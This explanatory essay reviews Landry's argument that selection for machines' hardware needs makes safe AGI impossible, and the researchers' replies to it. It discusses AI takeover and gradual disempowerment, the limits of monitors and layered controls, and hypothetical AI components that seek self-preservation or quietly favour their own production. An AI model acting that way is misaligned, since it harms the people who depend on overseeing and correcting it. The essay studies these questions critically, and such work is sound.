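In a comment on the summary, Landry generalized this, writing that two agents will tend towards alignment to the degree that they share a metabolism and drift apart to the degree that they don't. According to the summary, however, carbon-based chips would reduce the toxicity but not the competition for resources. It also includes a counterexample to Landry's theory, which is that humans outcompeted chimpanzees despite their shared biology. Since the two species have nearly identical metabolisms, competition for resources seems to matter more than shared chemistry.

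### Land and heat

Rutt doubted that machines would take up enough room to matter. He guessed that the world's few hundred chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and its data centres into 1,000. Together, those areas would be about 0.002% of the Earth's land. Farming, roads and cities have done far more damage.

Landry replied that pollution spreads beyond the foundry, and that demand affects land far away. Most people in cities never till a field, but farmers clear land to feed them. He expects machinery to create the same kind of demand for mines and chemical plants, first on behalf of people and later on its own. The small starting area is also less reassuring than it looks, because 1,100 square miles of machinery growing by only about 2.2% a year would cover all the land on Earth within 500 years.

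To support his case, Landry said that if energy consumption keeps rising at the rate of the last thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in well under 400 years. The main question is whether consumption would keep growing for that long.

This is wrong by a wide margin. A surface as hot as the Sun's, at about 5,770 kelvin, radiates some 63 million watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth that is about 3.2 × 10^22 watts, or 1.6 billion times the 20 terawatts that people use now. The time needed to get there at a yearly growth rate g is

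t = ln(1.6 × 10^9) / ln(1 + g).

At 2.3% annual growth, or roughly tenfold every century, the Earth would match the Sun in about 930 years. Matching it in 400 years would take growth of about 5.4% a year. Historical growth has been slower than either rate. Rutt estimated that humanity's impact, measured by population and energy use, had grown about 130-fold since 1700, which works out at 1.5% a year. At that rate, it would take about 1,400 years.

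Landry may have been thinking of the boiling point of water. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to that temperature in a little over 400 years. That would also kill nearly everything, so the error doesn't affect his broader point that past trends cannot continue.

Rutt drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. He quoted the economist Herb Stein's remark that if something can't go on forever, it won't. He proposed capping energy use at 4,000 watts per person, about the level in Portugal, where people live well. For eight billion people, that would total 32 terawatts, 60% more than today. Landry liked the idea but said people would have to agree on the cap and enforce it together.

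Physical limits alone would not protect people. Machines would also fail in extreme heat, but people would die first. Rutt's cap would work only while people still had the power to impose it.

### Economic decoupling

Landry thinks people will lose that power because the economy will no longer depend on them. He divides all trade into three markets: physical labour, intelligence, and reproduction, by which he means sex and the raising of families. Machines are already stronger and more durable than people, and a factory owner will choose a robot if it is cheaper over time. In 2023 he suggested that within ten years there might not be much room for people in the market for intelligence either. Humans and machines never traded with each other in the market for reproduction. Once people have nothing left to sell, he argues, there will be no economic reason for machines to take their needs into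 account or to maintain any barrier on their behalf.

Landry expects even the owners to lose their place. Someone who controls the machines has a reason not to teach his heir too much about them, in case the heir takes over early. After a few generations, nobody at the top would understand the system either. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since many ruling families have trained their successors well.

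Rutt pointed out that some people would welcome most of this, because if machines can provide everything, people can spend their time singing, dancing and playing the banjo. This idea is known as fully automated luxury communism. Landry replied by citing the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted mechanisation in the early nineteenth century. People promised them more leisure too, but the profits went to the owners of the machines. The comparison arguably understates his case. British wages eventually rose, but factories still needed workers then, and in his scenario they would not.

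Rutt attributed the Luddites' fate to who owned the machines. He argued that society could own them, and that AI could calculate what to make and how to distribute it, a problem that defeated central planners in the twentieth century. People would still decide what they wanted. Landry thought the planners had failed instead because somebody always finds a way to bend such a system to private advantage. He also asked how anyone would know that the AI was not quietly favouring its own production. Rutt proposed watching it closely and intervening if it strayed, and Landry asked who would watch it.

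Rutt and Landry did not settle this disagreement, which goes back to the inspectors in the worked example. Rutt assumes that people who no longer do the work will still supervise it. Landry thinks people will give up supervision too, because it is expensive and the machines seem to do it better.

His evidence in 2023 was how AI companies worked. He supposed that OpenAI had automated a little more of its toolchain with each version of GPT, and that chip manufacturers were doing the same. He said that at some point "you just start factoring out the human desires."

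Better tools alone do not take people out of the design process, though. A company that automates its toolchain can still decide what to build and which models to keep. For the machinery to sustain itself in Landry's sense, automation would also have to replace the people in the mines, power stations and chemical plants that keep the hardware running.

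## How AI safety researchers responded

AI safety researchers mostly encountered Landry's argument through Remmelt Ellen, who posted summaries of it under the name Remmelt on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where much of the field's informal debate takes place. Ellen coordinates AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field. He was doubtful at first. Landry spent three hours on a call answering his questions, and Ellen wrote that some answers made sense while others sounded to him like "a word salad". After months of checking, he accepted the argument. He wrote more than ten summaries leading up to *The Control Problem* (2023), which he posted on LessWrong two months after Landry's second conversation with Rutt.

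Ellen compared the search for safe AGI to the search for perpetual motion. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had bet tens of millions of dollars on a solution existing, and he suggested spending a few million to find out whether the problem is unsolvable. One reader replied that twenty years without a solution is weak evidence, since better-funded fields have had foundational problems go unsolved for longer. According to Ellen, most of the dozens of people he and Landry talked to were immediately sceptical and found reasons not to read on.

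### Christiano's light reading

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to one of Ellen's earlier posts. He said he had done only a light reading, mainly of one essay in which Landry compares his method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Christiano knew this mathematics and said he would welcome a similar impossibility result, but he didn't find one. Landry refers to "our proof" in the essay without giving one. Christiano thought the theorems served at best as an allegory, since the problems people care about in AI safety are not undecidable in the technical sense. He also asked what the argument had to do with AI in particular, since people have children even though a child, like an AI, changes its surroundings in ways too complicated to predict.

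The tone also put Christiano off. Landry had written that it is "100% possible to know" that safe AGI is 100% impossible, which Christiano considered an exaggerated way to talk even about perpetual motion. He guessed that the entire scientific community would see the writing as crankery.

Landry answered the point about certainty by saying that perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, and that conservation laws express symmetries in physics. He argued that anyone who doubts this must also reject logic, because each step in a proof is also a symmetry and can be reversed. This last claim is false. If Rex is a dog, it follows that Rex is an animal, but not the other way round. The rest of the reply shows only that people can know some things to be impossible, which Christiano more or less granted when he called certainty about perpetual motion a "forgivable exaggeration".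 Physicists can rule out perpetual motion machines because they can name and measure a quantity that stays constant, but Landry names no such quantity for AGI.

Ellen complained of a double standard, because nobody had demanded a proof from Christiano when he wrote that it "feels" as if it should be possible to avoid the worst misalignment. This is a fair complaint about the field, particularly if people build dangerous systems based on that feeling. But Christiano had offered only a hunch, and it's reasonable to ask Landry to show the proof he claimed to have. Ellen also thought that Christiano would have dismissed an outline of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in the same way. Gödel published his proof, though, and the mathematician John von Neumann saw the result's importance almost as soon as he heard of it.

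Ellen gave a better answer to Christiano's objection about children. He argued that a child needs the same air, water and temperature as its parents and stops growing at adult size, while machinery needs different conditions and can keep expanding. This distinguishes an AGI from a child and so meets the objection, but it is a claim about chemistry and industry that doesn't rely on the theorems.

### Landry's prose and a better objection

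Another researcher scanned a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, and could make no sense of it, partly because Landry gives words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" his own meanings. The researcher found some 50 pages of Landry's articles reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. They put the chance that the work was crankery above 90%. Someone else mocked Landry for laying out his arguments like a poem.

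Ellen replied that Landry breaks his sentences into short lines so that readers can check each claim, and that he and Landry had replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning" in their writing. He also pointed to people who took Landry seriously. Rutt likes to say that he reaches for his pistol when someone mentions metaphysics, yet he read Landry's book and interviewed him in three parts. This is some reason to give Landry a hearing, but neither Rutt's approval nor the odd layout shows whether selection would defeat control.

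The same critic raised a relevant objection. Semiconductor factories are highly automated, but their failures don't build up to the point of killing everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct errors.

Ellen answered that these factories also depend on living people. If a plant killed too many workers, others would refuse to work there, and the same goes for everyone who supplies its parts, power and materials. Machinery that needed no people wouldn't have this constraint, so only its built-in controls would keep it safe. This is one of the best replies in the debate. It explains why the good record of today's factories is weak evidence that those controls would hold, though it doesn't show that they would fail.

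### An aligned machine that sees the danger

On the EA Forum, Tamsin Leake objected that an aligned AI in sole control of the world would foresee the selection effect. It would recognise that drifting towards its own hardware's needs would kill people, and would do something else. As a last resort, it would shut down itself and every other AI. Leake imagined a first AI whose only act is to design a successor with error correction so good that its copies would almost never become corrupted before the heat death of the universe.

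Ellen thought this treated error-correcting codes as magical, since they protect only stored bits. He also argued that any such plan would need continual correction once it was used in the real world, and that Leake had the burden of proof.

Ellen is right about the burden of proof if the question is whether to build the machine. But Landry claims that safety is impossible, so Leake needs only one safe case that could happen, however unlikely. Leake's case is demanding, because the first AI would have to get its successor right without trying it out in the world. Ellen showed that Leake had not proved it would work, but did not show that it couldn't.

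A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* made a similar point with a story about a villager bitten by a werewolf. The villager learns that there is no cure and that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. The reader expected the villager to kill himself first, and an aligned AI to do the same. Landry objected that the story assumes the AI stays aligned long enough to act on its concern. He added that an AI that found lasting alignment impossible might stop caring about people and pursue something else.

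WillPetillo, who wrote the summary, gave a more useful answer. An AI still inside a laboratory might only need to persuade its operators that building it was a bad idea. An AI already deployed around the world might make things worse by shutting down, because the parts hardest to switch off would survive. The villager's solution therefore works only if the AI discovers the danger early.

Another commenter, Dakara, proposed a hundred layers of defence, with the working layers replacing any that malfunctioned. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of all hundred failing in the same year would be 10^−200. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a flaw that disabled every layer at once, the chance of at least one such flaw over a thousand years would be about 10%, and adding more layers with the same weakness wouldn't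 reduce it.

Landry's favourite example fits this problem. A Boeing airliner lost a door panel in flight because someone had left out the bolts, even though Boeing and its regulator both had inspection procedures. He argued, correctly, that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. But he had also recommended aviation's safety threshold to Rutt, and the industry meets that threshold even though its workers sometimes forget things.

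Dakara also questioned whether the AI needed to last, since it might spend 20 years giving humanity useful technology and then destroy itself. Landry replied that there might be other AIs, or that some of the AI's parts might want to preserve themselves. Either could happen, but he gave no reason to think that one of them must.

### Leaving Earth, symbiosis and India's cattle

The longest exchange under *The Control Problem* was between Ellen and a commenter named Mitchell, who liked the idea of machines as a new ecology but thought the claim of impossibility only weakened it. Mitchell compared machines to the oxygen-breathing organisms that probably displaced most of an older, oxygen-free ecosystem. This is a good precedent for Landry up to a point, but the displacement was incomplete, and microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and the human gut.

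Mitchell suggested that machines could go elsewhere, since they have the rest of the solar system to use. Ellen replied that a population doesn't make decisions. An invasive species in Australia won't agree to move to another island, and if most machines left Earth, those that stayed would still have its resources. He thought that virtually all the machines would have to show restraint for anyone to be saved. This follows if nobody polices them. But if the restrained majority removes defectors faster than they multiply, as the inspectors do in the example of the 10,000 AGIs, having a few at any one time need not be fatal.

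Another possibility was symbiosis, since different species have often come to depend on each other. Ellen answered that those partners were all organic, and that self-sufficient machines would have no exchange with people to maintain. He seems right that a partnership needs something from both sides. One between people and machines would have to begin before the machines could do without us, and something would have to preserve it afterwards.

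Mitchell's example of such preservation was India, where the Hindu majority could eat cattle but has never accepted doing so. Ellen said that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is a short time in human evolution. He added that cattle need nearly the same environment as people and that Indians milk them. Another reader pointed out that a family without enough grazing land can still own a cow that wanders and feeds on other people's land.

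The usefulness of cattle supports Ellen's argument, since people would have no milk to offer a machine. His point about time works against him, because Landry expects machines to end life within 500 to 1,000 years, and a custom that lasts 4,000 years would last at least four times as long. Ellen could reply that machines would pass through far more generations in that time. He would then have to show that restraint weakens with each generation, even when the machines can copy their rules exactly.

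Mitchell concluded that these were arguments for practical difficulty, not logical impossibility, and that some minds in some worlds would manage to control their own evolution while others would not. Ellen answered that there is a "fundamental inequality" between evolution, which can work through every physical effect a machine has, and control, which reaches only the effects that something can sense, model and correct. He also reported that another reader found this "more asserted than proven".

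The number of effects is a poor measure of the strength of selection. Most effects, such as the faint sound of a cooling fan, don't affect whether a machine lasts or multiplies, so selection cannot act on them. Ellen said that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI companies, so his policy doesn't depend on his strongest claim.

### From proof to plausibility

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the series that includes the nine-step summary, still describes the theory as a claim of impossibility in principle. In the summary itself, WillPetillo argues only that the theory is plausible and takes no position on whether it is true, though he had become less sceptical as he came to understand it.

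Ellen and one reader agreed that the main crux was the fifth step, the claim that an AI needs more control than any system can have. When the reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied by asking whether people would recognise a proof if they saw unfamiliar squiggles on a whiteboard. He wanted anyone judging the argument to spend at least a fifth as long on it as he spent explaining it to them. A second reader suspected that the proofs relied on infinite time, in which everything possible happens, and said that on a timescale that matters, the theory seemed to require an incompetent superintelligence that had neglected to monitor itself. WillPetillo accepted the word "incompetent" in a limited sense, because he was describing a machine that fails at a task no machine could do.

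A formula posted during the debate with Dakara condenses the dilemma:

y = x^a − x^b

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, which is good when positive. The exponent a sets how fast the power of the AI's control system grows, and b sets how fast the amount it has to control grows. If b is larger than a, the AI does good only while x is below 1. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, y is 0.125 at x = 0.5 and −4 at x = 2. The theory holds only if b is larger than a and an AI with x below 1 is too weak to avert disaster, for instance by stopping others from building a more dangerous one.

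Nobody in the debate proved either premise. The threshold of 1 also depends on how the formula is written. If control starts with a thousandfold advantage, so that y = 1,000x² − x³, the threshold moves to x = 1,000, and an AI could perhaps do a lot of good before reaching it. WillPetillo and Dakara ended on friendly terms, agreeing that the relative strength of the two forces was the central question and that people could investigate it.

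Ellen has since stated his standard in terms of probability. *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?* (Remmelt, 2025) defines alignment as, at a minimum, controlling an AGI's parts so that the probability that they don't cause human extinction stays above some high, guaranteed floor. This standard is more reasonable than certainty, but to show that no AGI could meet it, Ellen would need the growth rates and error rates that his summaries lack.

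### The model with Anders Sandberg

Landry worked with Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on existential risk at Oxford, on the most promising attempt to make the argument precise. Sandberg spent six hours discussing the argument, and the two then set out to build a mathematical model of "uncontainability". They wanted to show that no control system could restrict an AGI's outputs well enough, over time, to stop their effects from killing people.

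Ellen named the "hashiness" model after cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that changing one digit of the input gives a completely different result. The model concerns what share of an AGI's possible output sequences would be lethal and how thoroughly these are mixed with the harmless ones. A simple control system can avoid the lethal sequences if the two kinds are neatly separated, but a system simpler than the AGI may be unable to tell them apart if they are scattered as a hash function would scatter them.

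A control system may be able to tell harmless outputs from lethal ones even when the two are thoroughly mixed. Suppose each output is a string of ones and zeros, and the strings with an odd number of ones are lethal. Changing any single digit turns a harmless string into a lethal one or the reverse, yet a control system with one bit of memory can tell them apart by tracking whether the number of ones is odd. Landry and Sandberg would have to show that the difference is also hard to compute, and that the effects of real machinery on human bodies resemble this case. Even then, an AGI might avoid the problem by using only a small set of outputs that its designers understood.

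The critic who had scanned Landry's book read the research proposal and did not expect the joint paper to be crankery. The critic expected a result resembling Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, which concerns how far a controller must contain a model of what it controls. Such a result would be slightly relevant to AI, the critic thought, but its premises would be too strong for it to settle much. During the debate with Dakara, WillPetillo wrote that someone else was still working on a proof. No paper from the collaboration seems to have appeared by December 2026.

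### Two better-known arguments

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without claiming that safe AGI is impossible. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between militaries selects for power-seeking AI, because selfish agents usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. Like Landry's argument, his relies on variation and selection and doesn't require anyone to intend the result. But he expects that people can counter these pressures by carefully designing the agents' motivations, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation.

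Ellen thinks Hendrycks leaves out too much by looking only at whole agents, because selection can also act on their components, put old functions to new uses, and favour physical needs that no agent represents as a goal. The critic of Landry's book preferred Hendrycks's version. The critic argued that if people can change incentives so that harmless AIs do better, an evolutionary argument cannot justify 99% confidence in disaster, especially as respected scientists since Malthus have got such arguments wrong.

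In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues come closest to Landry's economic argument. They observe that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions lose a reason to serve human interests, and a loss of human control in one area spreads to others, as when companies use wealth from automation to influence governments. People could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize it.

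Ellen's reply about semiconductor factories makes nearly the same point as Kulveit and colleagues, who apply it to whole societies. Their argument doesn't depend on machines needing different temperatures or a world without oxygen. They also think people might still prevent the outcome, for example by measuring human influence and limiting how much of it passes to AI. Landry goes further, claiming that selection for hardware's needs would then make the planet uninhabitable.
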